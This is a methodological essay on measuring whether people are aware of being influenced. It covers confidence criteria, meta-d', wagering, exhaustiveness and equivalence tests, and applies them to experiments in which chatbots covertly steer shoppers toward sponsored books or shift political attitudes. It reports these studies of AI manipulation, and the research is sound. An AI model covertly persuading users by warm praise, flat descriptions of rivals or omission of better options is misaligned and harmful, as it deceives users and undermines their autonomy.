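*Unconscious knowledge of artificial grammars is applied strategically* (Dienes, Altmann and colleagues, 1995) introduced two standard tests for knowledge that people are unaware of having. The *guessing criterion* uses only the answers that a person calls guesses. If those answers are right more often than chance, the person has some knowledge without being aware of it. The *zero-correlation criterion* compares confidence with accuracy. People who can tell when they know something should be right more often when they feel confident. If their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, they apparently can't tell their knowledge from guesswork.

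In *Gambling on the unconscious*, Dienes and Seth (2009) applied both criteria to a task in which students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The students then learned that there were rules, but not what they were, and judged whether each of 60 new strings obeyed them. After each judgment, 30 students said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree, while another 40 placed a small or large bet. Overall, judgments were right 60% of the time with low confidence and 73% with high confidence. Since guessing would give 50%, the students seemed to have some knowledge they were aware of and some they weren't. Dienes describes this mixture as typical.

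Confidence ratings have a practical advantage over asking people what they noticed, because the researcher doesn't need to know which feature of a reply revealed the steering. Any information that people knowingly use should raise their confidence. This helps with chatbots, since researchers often don't know their critical features.

### A worked example

Suppose a shopper judges 200 pairs of replies and picks the steered one 126 times, or 63%. They call half of their answers guesses and say they are sure of the rest. The table shows two ways this could turn out:

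| Shopper's rating | Answers | Correct, if confidence is uninformative | Correct, if confidence is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 100 | 63 | 56 |
| "Sure" | 100 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 126 | 126 |

If confidence is uninformative, the shopper meets both criteria, because the "guesses" are right more often than chance would explain and the "sure" answers are no more accurate than the guesses. If confidence is informative, the shopper is right more often when sure, and 56 correct guesses out of 100 could easily be luck.

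A 14-point difference reflects nearly as much self-knowledge as this shopper could have. Someone who gets only 63% right has weak evidence about most pairs, so they can't know very accurately which of their answers are correct. The measure *meta-d'*, devised by Maniscalco and Lau, accounts for this limit.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, define meta-d' as the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. An ideal observer is an imaginary person who uses all the evidence behind a choice when rating their confidence in it. If such a person has sensitivity d, favours neither position, and says "sure" whenever the evidence for either reply exceeds a cutoff k, then

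P(sure, given a correct answer) = Φ(d/2 − k) / Φ(d/2)

P(sure, given a wrong answer) = Φ(−d/2 − k) / Φ(−d/2)

Meta-d' is the value of d that reproduces both of the shopper's actual rates. In the informative case, the shopper was sure of 70 of the 126 correct answers (56%) and 30 of the 74 wrong ones (41%), which gives a meta-d' of 0.63. In the uninformative case, both rates are 50% and meta-d' is 0. Researchers then divide by the sensitivity of the choices themselves:

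M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

Here d' is 0.66, so the M-ratio is 0.95 in the informative case and 0 in the other. (The earlier forced-choice formula gives a d' of about 0.47 for the same 63%. Meta-d' uses the gap between the two possible orders of the replies, which is √2 times as large.)

Researchers usually take an M-ratio of 1 to mean that the person used all the available evidence to judge their confidence, and a lower value to mean that they lost some of it. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns against assuming this. For example, mixing easy and hard items can inflate the score, which matters here because a set of chatbot replies will probably contain both blatant and subtle steering.

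A high M-ratio also doesn't mean that people's confidence is realistic. In an example from Servajean and Servajean, someone rates every correct answer 100% and every wrong one 99%. The ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, even though the person is far too confident about the wrong answers.

### When a "guess" is weak knowledge

An ideal observer who was right 63% of the time and called half of their answers guesses would get about 56% of those guesses right. If they said "sure" only a tenth of the time and called the rest guesses, about 61% of the guesses would be right. With enough answers, they would meet the guessing criterion even though they had used all their evidence and just had a high standard for saying "sure".

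Dienes distinguishes two cases in which a person has reliable information but says they are guessing. They may sincerely believe they are guessing, which is the lack of awareness that researchers want to find. Or they may think they know a little but say "guess" anyway, in which case they misreport their confidence. The rating is the same in both cases. Schmidt (2015), in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*, makes a similar objection to experiments that treat every "not seen" response as a case of unconscious perception, since a strict response criterion can also produce that response.

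Clear instructions help because a "guess" in everyday speech can include a decent hunch. Dienes and Seth therefore told participants that it meant having no knowledge at all, as if they had flipped a coin.

Caution affects the zero-correlation criterion less. The cautious ideal observer would be right about 81% of the time when sure and 61% when guessing, so their confidence would still correlate with their accuracy. But a lack of correlation has other possible explanations besides a lack of awareness. Dienes points out that conscious and unconscious knowledge might be equally accurate, in which case the "sure" answers would reflect awareness even though they are no better than the guesses.

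The correlation is also hard to measure precisely. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, caution against drawing strong conclusions from the absence of a correlation when the measures are unreliable. In the uninformative case above, the 95% interval for the difference between "sure" and "guess" answers runs from about −13 to 13 points. An ideal observer's difference would be about 15 points, so even 200 answers are barely enough to distinguish no self-knowledge from the maximum.

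People have different standards for reporting confidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking them to compare their judgments instead of rating each one. In the *confidence forced-choice* method, which *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* describes, people make two judgments and then say which is more likely to be correct, so a cautious person can't call both of them guesses.

### Betting on an answer

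*Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, 2007) proposed using bets instead of ratings. After each decision, the participant stakes a small or large amount, such as £1 or £2, and wins it if the decision was right or loses it if wrong. Anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong should bet high. Participants often bet low after correct decisions, and Persaud and colleagues concluded that they did not know they were correct. One of the tasks involved blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they can't see. Another used hidden letter rules, and Dienes reports that participants in that task were right 77% of the time when they bet low.

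The main objection is that people bet low because they dislike losing. If a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, the larger bet is attractive only to someone who is more than two-thirds sure. A shopper who knew they were right 63% of the time would therefore bet low on every pair and appear to have no awareness.

Experiments support this objection. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* varied the economic conditions separately from the stimuli and found that loss aversion affected bets even when the stimulus's visibility stayed the same. In Dienes and Seth's experiment, students who staked sweets on their answers bet low 63% of the time, while those who gave verbal ratings said "guess" only 46% of the time. More risk-averse students also appeared less aware on the betting measure, but not on the verbal one. However, *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious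 decision making* found that risk aversion accounted for only part of the effect in a gambling task.

Dienes and Seth therefore tried a version in which nobody could lose anything. After judging a string of letters, each of 30 students picked one of two face-down cards, knowing that one of the two cards would win a sweet. They could then bet on the card or on their own judgment, and were told to bet on the card if they had no preference. They bet on the card 28% of the time, yet 58% of their judgments in those cases were correct.

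Measuring confidence with a choice between two gambles would work well with chatbots. After picking the reply they think is steered, a shopper could choose between winning a prize if they are right and winning it if a coin lands heads. Choosing the coin is a much clearer sign of low confidence than saying "guess", though Dienes and Seth acknowledge that people can misunderstand random processes.

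### Rating the experience

On the Perceptual Awareness Scale, people rate how clearly they saw something instead of how confident they are. Its four levels are no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and an absolutely clear experience. Ramsøy and Overgaard developed it by briefly showing people shapes and letting them create their own categories.

In *Measuring consciousness*, Sandberg (2010) compared the Perceptual Awareness Scale with confidence ratings and bets in a visual task. The scale tracked accuracy most closely, followed by confidence and then betting. But *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* describes a later comparison in which the scale did best when people gave their rating after identifying the stimulus, and confidence did best when they gave it before.

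Researchers can't apply the scale directly to chatbots, because users see every word of a reply clearly. Researchers could instead ask users how clear their impression of a slant was, but they would first have to test whether such a scale works. A shopper who reports a vague impression may have noticed something else, such as an irritating tone.

The choice of scale can matter for confidence ratings too. In a hard version of the letter task, with accuracy around 55%, Tunney and Shanks found a relationship between confidence and accuracy when participants rated their confidence as high or low, but not when they used a scale from 50% to 100%. Dienes later compared six scales and found that none was consistently best. Researchers who use language models to judge steering should test the choice of scale separately for those models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that models' confidence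 ratings were more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100.

A shopper may be confident that a chatbot steered them without knowing how they could tell. Dienes compares this to knowing that a sentence in one's native language is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. In a 2005 experiment, Dienes and Scott asked participants whether each judgment about a letter string came from a guess, intuition, a rule they could state or a memory. Judgments of all four kinds were right more often than chance. A researcher could ask shoppers a similar question. A shopper who answers "intuition" has noticed the slant, but might not be able to say that the chatbot made the other books sound dull.

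### How many answers a researcher needs

Rahnev tested 17 measures of how well confidence tracks accuracy, using six large datasets from visual and other perceptual tasks. In one test, Rahnev altered a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence in correct answers and raising it in wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should.

Reliability was more of a problem. *Split-half reliability* is the correlation between scores from two halves of a person's answers, and *test-retest reliability* is the agreement between scores from different days. For both, a value of 1 is perfect.

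| Answers used for each score | Split-half reliability, average of 17 measures | Test-retest reliability of the M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The test-retest figures come from only one group of 70 people, but they suggest that a person's M-ratio on one day poorly predicts their M-ratio on another. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use M-ratio to label individual users as unaware. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person, and ideally 400 for research on differences between individuals.

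Accuracy also needs to be fairly high. The M-ratio becomes unstable when d' is close to zero, so Rahnev advises aiming for a d' above 1, or about 69% correct. The e-book estimates predict only 63% for the openly persuasive chatbot and 55% for the concealed one, which is below the 60% cutoff Rahnev used to exclude participants. A researcher could make the steering more obvious to get a stable M-ratio, but would then learn less about subtle steering.

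Meta-d' rises steeply as the task gets easier, so comparing it between a blatant chatbot and a subtle one would mostly show that blatant steering is easier to spot. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by d', largely corrects for difficulty. However, in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) found in data from 6,912 people that no current measure was completely independent of accuracy.

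Most studies of AI influence ask each person about awareness only once. Dienes warns that with one answer per person, differences in personality can distort the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Suppose 200 shoppers each judge one pair. Half are bold and always say "sure", and half are timid and always say "guess". If both halves are right 63% of the time, the results will match the uninformative case in the table, even if every shopper has a good sense of which answers are likely to be wrong. Conversely, if people who know a lot about chatbots are both more accurate and more confident, confidence will track accuracy across the group, even if nobody can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

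Asking people how good they are at noticing influence won't fix this. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* found that people who rated themselves as better at monitoring their own thinking tended to be worse at it on some measures and no better on others.

Collecting 100 answers from each shopper would be slow, and after an hour of comparing replies, shoppers would probably be much better at spotting steering than an ordinary user. As a compromise, 50 shoppers could judge 20 pairs each, giving 1,000 answers in total. The researcher could compare the accuracy of each shopper's "sure" and "guess" answers, then average the differences. This would test whether confidence tracks accuracy in the group without requiring a reliable score for each shopper. For more complex measures, the free software *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) provides all 17 that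 Rahnev tested, along with optional models for analysing a whole group together.

### Which confidence ratings a researcher can score

All of these methods require the researcher to know which answers are right. The researcher can know this for slant, because they know which reply was steered. They can also know it for a yes-or-no question about whether a conversation was steered, as long as some conversations were not.

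Meta-d' measures how well a person's confidence ratings separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones. It can't be calculated for an individual's confidence that "the chatbot didn't influence my choice", because nobody knows what that person would have chosen without the chatbot, so the answer can't be scored as correct or incorrect.

A researcher can still check whether a group is overconfident. In the e-book experiment's persuasion arm, at most 44% of the people who chose a sponsored book would have chosen one without the persuasive wording. If those people had said, on average, that they were 90% sure they would have chosen one anyway, the group would have been overconfident by at least 46 percentage points, though some of its members could have had excellent reasons to be sure.

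## Why failing to report an influence does not prove unawareness

Suppose a researcher asks a well-chosen question straight after the purchase, and shoppers who used a steered chatbot do no better than guessing. This result shows that they were unaware of the steering only if the question would have detected any awareness they had. Reingold and Merikle (1988), in *Using direct and indirect measures to study perception without awareness*, argued that a direct measure has to be *exhaustive*, meaning that it detects all relevant awareness.

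### What a score of zero implies

Schmidt (2008), in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, sets out the argument in symbols. Let c be the amount of information about the steering that a shopper is conscious of, and u the amount that affects them without their being conscious of it. Neither can be negative. The indirect measure I might be the rise in sales of the promoted book, and the direct measure D might be how far people's answers about the steering beat guessing. Each may depend on both kinds of information:

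I = I(c, u) and D = D(c, u)

Schmidt assumes only that both measures are *weakly monotonic*, meaning that more information never lowers either one.

If sales rise, then c, u or both must be above zero. To show that u is, the researcher has to rule out that conscious information alone raised sales. A D of zero doesn't rule this out, because a weakly monotonic measure can stay at zero while c grows. Suppose c is a shopper's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 10, and shoppers report bias only when it exceeds 3. One shopper has a c of 2 and a u of 0, and another has a c of 0 and a u of 2. Both might buy the promoted book, and neither would report bias, so the researcher couldn't tell them apart.

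Schmidt compares such a measure to an old barometer whose needle sometimes sticks until somebody knocks on the case, so the air pressure may have changed even if the needle hasn't moved.

The conclusion does follow if D is *strictly* monotonic in c, so that every increase in c, however small, raises D:

1. If c were above zero, D(c, u) would be greater than D(0, u).
2. D(0, u) is at least zero, because people with no information can only guess, and unconscious information cannot lower their score.
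3. So if D is zero, c must be zero.
4. I(0, u) is then above zero, which means that u must be too.

Reingold and Merikle also wanted a direct measure to be *exclusive*, meaning that it responds only to conscious information. Suppose a shopper who noticed nothing has to name the promoted book. They might pick the title that comes to mind most easily, and be right because the chatbot kept repeating it. D would then be above zero even though the shopper was unaware of the steering.

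Schmidt and Biafora call exclusiveness desirable but not logically necessary, and the second step above shows why. If unconscious information raises D, a researcher can overestimate awareness and miss a real unconscious influence, but the higher D can't make an unconscious influence appear where there is none.

That second step may fail with a chatbot, though, because shoppers who have come to like a book may be less willing to call its description biased. Persuasion would then lower D while noticing raised it, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving D at zero. Viewers have no motive to defend a masked arrow. Exclusiveness therefore matters more for chatbots than for arrows, at least when being persuaded would change how people answer the question.

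Schmidt points out that a researcher wouldn't need a direct measure if the indirect measure responded only to unconscious information. Purchases don't meet that condition, since people buy books partly for reasons they are aware of.

### Covering the right cues and picking them up

Schmidt and Biafora divide exhaustiveness into two requirements. A measure has *exhaustive validity* if people's answers draw on every relevant cue. It has *exhaustive reliability* if their answers reflect any increase in those cues.

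Research on the Implicit Association Test shows that unreliable and invalid measures can both make people seem unaware of their attitudes. In the test, researchers infer people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition* (Uhlmann, 2014) recounts how early studies found almost no correlation between test scores and the attitudes people reported, which led researchers to conclude that people didn't know they had the attitudes the test measured. Later studies found robust correlations after correcting for random measurement error, which had made the measures less reliable. The correlations also strengthened when researchers improved validity by asking people for their gut feelings instead of their considered attitudes. These results indicate that people had some awareness of the attitudes.

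The relevant cues depend on what the researcher wants to know. Schmidt and Biafora suggest that only perceptual cues may matter in an experiment with masked images, while hunches matter in research on intuitive decisions. Someone studying chatbots therefore has to decide whether a shopper who felt uneasy but couldn't say why counts as having noticed the chatbot's influence.

Studies of chatbots can easily fail on validity. A single question about "bias" can miss people who noticed the slant but define bias narrowly or approved of the slant. The "reasonable and balanced" item in the writing experiments could have missed people who approved.

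Some users may have noticed only one of several tactics. Suppose a chatbot praises the promoted novel, describes its rivals flatly and leaves out a better book, and 20% of shoppers notice each tactic, with no overlap. Then 60% have noticed something, but at most 20% would report it if asked about only one tactic. Even fewer might report it if asked a general question, because a shopper who spotted one flat description could reasonably think the advice was fair overall.

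Requiring a yes-or-no answer can also make reports less reliable, because people with a weak impression have to choose one or the other. Schmidt objected to taking "not seen" answers at face value, including those in an experiment by Tony Ro. Ro had concluded that when people said they hadn't perceived a stimulus, the trial had been the same for them as one without it. Some of them may have had a faint impression, but the researcher can't count such cases because nobody else can observe the impression.

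Participants who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to think back over the conversation, and clicking "no" may be the quickest way through the survey. Schmidt and Biafora note that someone who always gives the same answer still satisfies weak monotonicity. If 30% of participants clicked "no" whether or not they were aware, a measured awareness rate that should have been 50% would be 35%. Paying for correct answers would help, but not with questions that have no correct answer, such as whether the writing assistant was "reasonable and balanced".

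Fixing all these problems would make a question much better, but it still wouldn't be exhaustive. In Schmidt and Biafora's account, a measure is either exhaustive or not. They consider exhaustive reliability an untenable assumption because it would require an infinitely sensitive measure.

### A card trick that works through ordinary talk

The same difficulty arises in an experiment that is more like a conversation than the masked-arrow experiment is. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, tested a trick by the illusionist Derren Brown. The performer asks a spectator to think of a playing card, and suggests the three of diamonds with words and gestures that the spectator can hear and see. For example, the performer traces a diamond shape in the air while asking the spectator to imagine a screen, then makes pointing gestures that suggest the number three.

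Pailhès and Kuhn randomly assigned 90 people to watch the trick live or on video. Overall, 17.8% chose the three of diamonds and 38.9% chose a three of any suit. In a separate group of 23, who watched a video of the same performer without the suggestive words and gestures, nobody chose the three of diamonds. Live and recorded performances worked about equally well. The gestures seem to have suggested the number more effectively than the suit, because people did not choose diamonds significantly more often than the comparison group did.

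The trick very probably works, although the comparison group had only 23 people. None of them chose the card, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about 15%. But earlier research found that people seldom name this card, and a random pick from a full deck would produce it only 2% of the time. In another study of 240 people, Pailhès and Kuhn found that 15.4% chose it.

It also avoids a problem with the e-book experiment, where up to 44% of the people who chose a sponsored book under persuasion might have chosen one anyway. If 2% of people would have thought of the three of diamonds without the gestures, the trick influenced at least 14 of the 16 who chose it, so nearly all of them would have been wrong to deny that the performance had affected their choice.

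The participants first rated how free and how in control they had felt. They then said whether they knew why they had chosen their card, and finally whether they had noticed any gestures.

| Question | Result | How someone who had seen through the trick could answer |
|---|---|---|
| How free did the choice feel? (0 to 100) | 83.5 among those who chose the target, 80 among the rest | High, because they could have named another card |
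| How much control did you feel? (0 to 100) | 77.1 among those who chose the target, 73.9 among the rest | High, for the same reason |
| Do you know why you chose it? | 3 of the 16 who chose the target said yes | No, if they weren't sure that the gestures had made the difference |
| Did you notice any gestures? | 72.2% of all participants noticed some | Yes, without saying what the gestures meant |

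Pailhès and Kuhn conclude that participants were unaware that the performer's gestures might have influenced them. The evidence does show that few people volunteered the right explanation. Of the 35 who chose a three, seven said they knew why they had chosen it, and only three of those mentioned the gestures. One of the other four said they always seemed to count in threes.

None of the questions was exhaustive, however. The ratings of freedom and control measured how people felt about the choice, not whether they noticed the critical feature, which was the link between a gesture and a card. Comparing people who chose the target with people who didn't can't fix this, because both groups saw the same gestures. The question about reasons required people to work out what had caused their choice. The question about gestures came closest to the critical feature, and most people answered yes to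 it. Nobody recalled all of the suggestive gestures, but 19 people mentioned a rectangle, screen or diamond shape that the performer had drawn with both hands.

Pailhès and Kuhn could have asked participants which card the performer had been trying to suggest. They could also have replayed the gestures so that answers depended less on memory. But people might then work out a meaning they had missed the first time.

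A different card trick shows that people can rate a choice as free even when it was influenced. In *Exploring Psychology with Magic*, Olson (2015) describes flipping through a deck in about half a second while people silently chose a card. Olson held one card in view longer than the others, and it was probably the only one they could see clearly. Of 105 people, 103 chose it, and about nine in ten of those said they had felt free to choose any card.

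Olson asked 61 of the people who chose the target why they had picked it. Eleven said that it was the only card they had seen clearly, and eight that it "stood out". These 19 people had identified the feature that determined their choice, yet only 10 of the 103 had said that the choice didn't feel free, so at least nine must have named the feature after saying they felt free. They may not have realised that Olson had arranged for them to see one card best. But a researcher who had relied on the question about freedom would have missed both their awareness of the feature and any awareness of the intent.

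### The dispute over the default assumption

In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, Uhlmann objects to assuming that people were aware whenever researchers can't prove they were unaware. Uhlmann agrees that poor questions have hidden a good deal of awareness, but points out that unawareness is usually a null result, meaning that the researcher looked for awareness and didn't find it. A sceptic can always say afterwards that the question wasn't good enough. Uhlmann therefore wants researchers who claim awareness to meet an equally heavy burden of proof.

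Other commentators shared parts of this concern. Hassin and Milyavsky (2014) questioned the default view and called for rigorous data on what consciousness contributes to decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that evidence of unawareness is only as good as the awareness measure, but thought that Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) worried that readers might conclude that unconscious influences on decisions do not exist "and never could". Greenwald and Draine (1998) had already made a similar complaint when they accused Merikle and Reingold of taking an "extreme position" on what research with subliminal words could establish.

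Newell and Shanks had denied that their standard was too strict, pointing to experiments that measured awareness during the task or used several questions that could check one another. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, they also accepted that some careful studies of subliminal stimuli appear to show real effects, and they expected researchers to establish unconscious influences under certain conditions. So they thought their standard could be met, but that almost all recent research on subliminal influences on decisions had fallen far short of it.

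Shanks and Newell also defended their default by arguing that conscious beliefs demonstrably cause behaviour. For example, a person who learns that a light switch is disconnected stops pressing it. In experiments on conditioning, where people learn that one event signals another, the learned response disappears when people are unaware of the connection. Shanks and Newell knew of no equally clear case in which a state that people could not report caused behaviour.

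This argument works well for the immediate cause of a purchase, such as a shopper's belief that the promoted novel is good, but poorly for the steering behind that belief. Knowing about the steering need not have helped cause the purchase, and might well have prevented it.

Uhlmann's proposed tests for awareness have a similar problem. The stricter one requires the influence to appear only among people who report being aware. That makes sense for conditioning, where knowing the connection produces the response. But shoppers who notice a slant may resist it, so the influence could be weakest among them. The test would then indicate no awareness, even if many shoppers were aware.

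Uhlmann also cites experiments in which priming weakened or reversed when people became more aware of the words or images used to influence them, and infers that the ordinary effect must be unconscious. Shanks and Newell reply that the effect could also weaken if people went from being slightly aware to being strongly aware. Similarly, if warning shoppers about a chatbot reduced its influence, this wouldn't prove that unwarned shoppers had noticed nothing.

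Uhlmann's demand that claims of awareness and unawareness meet the same burden of proof is the most useful part of the dispute for chatbot evaluators. If a test finds little awareness but the researcher doesn't know how much awareness the test misses, the result doesn't support a conclusion about whether users knew. The evaluator should then report awareness as undetermined.

### Setting an upper limit

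A researcher who can't prove that awareness was zero may still be able to show that it was low. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* recommends several ways to support a claim of chance performance, including an *equivalence test*. The researcher decides in advance how much awareness would be too little to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything greater. A non-significant result alone doesn't show that awareness was low, since a small study can miss a lot of it.

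For example, suppose a chatbot recommends five books to each of 300 shoppers, and describes one randomly chosen book more warmly than the rest. Afterwards, the researcher offers a small prize for naming that book. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If 22% of the shoppers are right, the 95% interval extends to about 26.7%. Treat each shopper as either knowing the answer or guessing. If a share k know it, then

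accuracy = k + 0.2(1 − k).

An accuracy of 26.7% gives a k of about 8%, so at most about 8% of the shoppers could name the promoted book because they had noticed its warmer description. Shoppers who just named their favourite book would probably raise the accuracy, because the chatbot made the promoted book more appealing. The 8% limit would then be higher than necessary, but still valid.

The limit is valid only if the test can detect awareness. The researcher can check this by giving the same test to an openly steered group, whose chatbot uses the same tactic so blatantly that hardly anyone could miss it. If 80% of that group name the right book, the test works for obvious steering. If only 25% do, the researcher can learn very little from the other group's 22%. The chatbot shouldn't announce which book it is promoting, because the test would then measure whether people remember the announcement.

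The labelled arm of the e-book experiment comes close to such a group, yet only 39.9% of its participants reported bias, despite the warning and the labels. The other 60% either overlooked the promotion or knew about it and didn't call it bias. If most of them knew, the question was a poor detector of awareness. (The study of covert political persuasion did better on this point, since its openly persuasive conversations sharply raised ratings of "trying to persuade".)

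An openly steered group can also help to correct the reported rates. If everyone in that group noticed the steering, and people who notice are equally ready to say so in both groups, then

share who noticed = (yes when steered − yes when unsteered) / (yes when openly steered − yes when unsteered).

With the rates from the persuasion, chat placement and labelled arms, the formula gives (22.3 − 10.7) / (39.9 − 10.7), or about 40%. Nearly twice as many people may therefore have noticed the promotion as reported it. This estimate is too high if some people in the labelled arm overlooked the labels, or if openly disclosed promotion seems less like bias. It is too low if the warning made people more willing to say yes. A group designed for the purpose, with the same instructions and no labels, would avoid some of these uncertainties.

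Testing users with a chatbot that steers them blatantly can show that the test detects strong awareness, but the test may still miss weaker awareness. The researcher should therefore include several strengths of steering, from blatant to barely perceptible, and find the weakest at which scores reliably beat guessing. Below that strength, users could score at chance and still have faint suspicions.

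The limit also applies only to the feature in the question. If at most 8% of shoppers could tell which book the chatbot described most warmly, many more might still have noticed that it left out a better book, or suspected that a company was paying for the warm description.

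## Tests that do not require proof of zero awareness

No question about steering, however sensitive, can prove that a shopper noticed nothing. Psychologists have therefore looked for evidence of unconscious influence that would be valid even if people were partly aware. They compare how strongly a stimulus affects behaviour with how well people can report it, look for cases in which influence grows as awareness shrinks, or tell people not to use the stimulus and check whether they use it anyway. Each design replaces the assumption of zero awareness with a different one, and all of these assumptions are harder to defend when the influence comes from a chatbot.

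### Comparing sensitivities

In many priming experiments, a hidden stimulus clearly affects how fast people press a key, yet people barely beat guessing when asked what it was. Researchers have often concluded that the key presses were more sensitive to the stimulus than the answers were. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because researchers calculate the two results differently. For the answers, they measure how often a person is right on a single trial. For the key presses, they test whether two average speeds differ, and averaging over thousands of trials can reveal a difference that is almost useless for identifying the stimulus on any single trial.

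Newborn boys, for example, weigh about a quarter of a standard deviation more than newborn girls. Someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time. But if a researcher weighs 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(2/3,000), or about 0.026 standard deviations. The difference itself is nearly ten times that. The same weights can therefore produce guesses that look almost random and averages that clearly differ.

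A fair comparison puts both measures in the same units. Meyen and colleagues do this by using the speed of each key press to guess what kind of trial it came from. They find a person's median response time, label every faster trial as one where the hidden and visible stimuli agreed and every slower trial as one where they conflicted, and count the correct labels. This gives a d' for the key presses to compare with the d' for the person's answers.

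Meyen and colleagues tried the method by repeating a well-known experiment that Dehaene and colleagues published in 1998. The 24 participants saw a masked number, then a visible one, and pressed a key to show whether the visible number was above or below five. Responses were 12 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of five, a highly significant effect. But the d' for the response times was only 0.25. When participants had to say whether the masked number was above or below five, their d' was 0.26. About 55% of the classifications were right in both cases.

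Another of their examples is more relevant to whether people can sense manipulation. Ten Brinke and colleagues reported in 2014 that people detect lies better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of suspects and judged who was lying, but were right only 49.6% of the time. Yet they responded faster to words such as "deceitful" after a brief, masked picture of a liar. Franz and von Luxburg later used the response times to pick out the liars and were right 50.6% of the time, not significantly better than the participants' own judgments.

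Meyen and colleagues also reanalysed 44 conditions from 15 influential studies that had claimed greater sensitivity in the indirect task. They found a significant advantage for the indirect task in 8 conditions, no significant difference in 35, and an advantage for the direct task in one. When they had to choose between methods, they chose the one more favourable to the original claims. Some of the 35 conditions could still contain a real indirect-task advantage too small to detect, and Meyen and colleagues accept that a few other experiments do show one. But in *Number processing outside awareness?*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) varied the visibility of masked numbers in three further experiments and never found an indirect-task advantage. When the numbers were easy to see, the direct task was more sensitive.

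### What choices and reports reveal about the chatbot

In the e-book experiment, the same method measures how well a shopper's choice, or their report of bias, reveals which chatbot they used. Under persuasion, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% in chat placement. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives

d' = z(61.2%) − z(26.8%) = 0.28 + 0.62 = 0.90.

The corresponding d' for reports of bias was 0.48. Someone who knew only whether a shopper had chosen a sponsored book could guess with 67% accuracy which of the two chatbots the shopper had used. If they knew only whether the shopper reported bias, their accuracy would be 56%.

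| Arm, compared with chat placement | d' for choices | d' for reports of bias | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 (0.03 to 0.82) |
| Labelled | 0.76 | 0.99 | −0.23 (−0.62 to 0.16) |
| Concealed | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 (−0.21 to 0.60) |

Salvi and colleagues did not publish the correlation between a shopper's choice and their report, so the intervals are wide enough to allow for any correlation. Even so, choices were more sensitive than reports in the plain persuasion arm, which means it passes the test that most of the 44 priming conditions failed.

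This still doesn't show that shoppers were unaware of anything. To conclude that they were, a researcher has to assume that people use what they consciously know at least as well when answering the question as when choosing. The assumption is reasonable for a masked number, because the number affects the key press through its size and the question is also about its size.

However, a shopper's choice can draw on conscious information that the question about bias doesn't cover. Suppose a shopper reads that the promoted novel is gripping and that its rival starts slowly. They remember both remarks, buy the promoted novel because of them, and think the chatbot gave a fair opinion. They were conscious of everything that persuaded them, but they answer "no" to the question about bias. Shoppers like this raise the d' for choices without raising the d' for reports.

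The result also depends heavily on the question asked. If Salvi and colleagues had asked which book the chatbot praised most, shoppers might have answered accurately enough to reverse the comparison. If persuasion made shoppers more reluctant to call the advice biased, the true figure for reports could be nearer 0.78 than 0.48, and an experiment of this size could not distinguish 0.78 from 0.90.

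The field experiment by Velez and colleagues shows the opposite pattern. Measured in standard deviations, both the covert campaign and the openly persuasive conversation changed ratings of "trying to persuade" about four times as much as they changed attitudes to basic income. People's ratings were therefore a better guide to which chatbot they had used than their attitudes were. This is partly because people disagree about basic income for reasons unrelated to any chatbot. Adjusting for their earlier attitudes removes much of that variation. The published standard errors suggest that the attitude effects would then be roughly 0.08 standard deviations for the covert campaign and 0.7 for the open conversation, still smaller than the changes in the ratings (0.128 and 1.55).

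### When influence rises as awareness falls

Schmidt recommends looking for a *double dissociation*, in which a change in the experiment makes the stimulus more influential while making people less aware of it. The argument starts by supposing that only conscious information, c, affects the measures of influence and awareness, and that more of it never lowers either one.

1. Between two conditions, the measure of awareness falls.
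2. Conscious information must have fallen too, because the measure could not have dropped if c had risen or stayed the same.
3. The influence must therefore have fallen or stayed the same.
4. But the influence rose, so something besides conscious information must have affected at least one of the measures.

The argument works even if the awareness question misses much of what people notice and they are partly aware throughout. People must be somewhat aware in at least one condition, or their awareness could not fall.

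Schmidt's main example comes from experiments with masked arrows by Vorberg and colleagues. With one combination of durations for the hidden arrow and the mask, lengthening the delay between them first made the arrow's direction harder to identify, then easier again. The arrow's effect on response times grew steadily, so over part of the range of delays, people became worse at identifying the arrow as it affected them more.

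The chatbot experiments mostly don't show this pattern. In the e-book chat arms without labels, sponsored choices and reports of bias both rose from chat placement to concealed persuasion to plain persuasion. Search placement had slightly fewer sponsored choices than chat placement and slightly more reports of bias, but both differences could easily be due to chance. In the field experiment, the open conversation likewise produced more influence and higher ratings of persuasion than the covert campaign.

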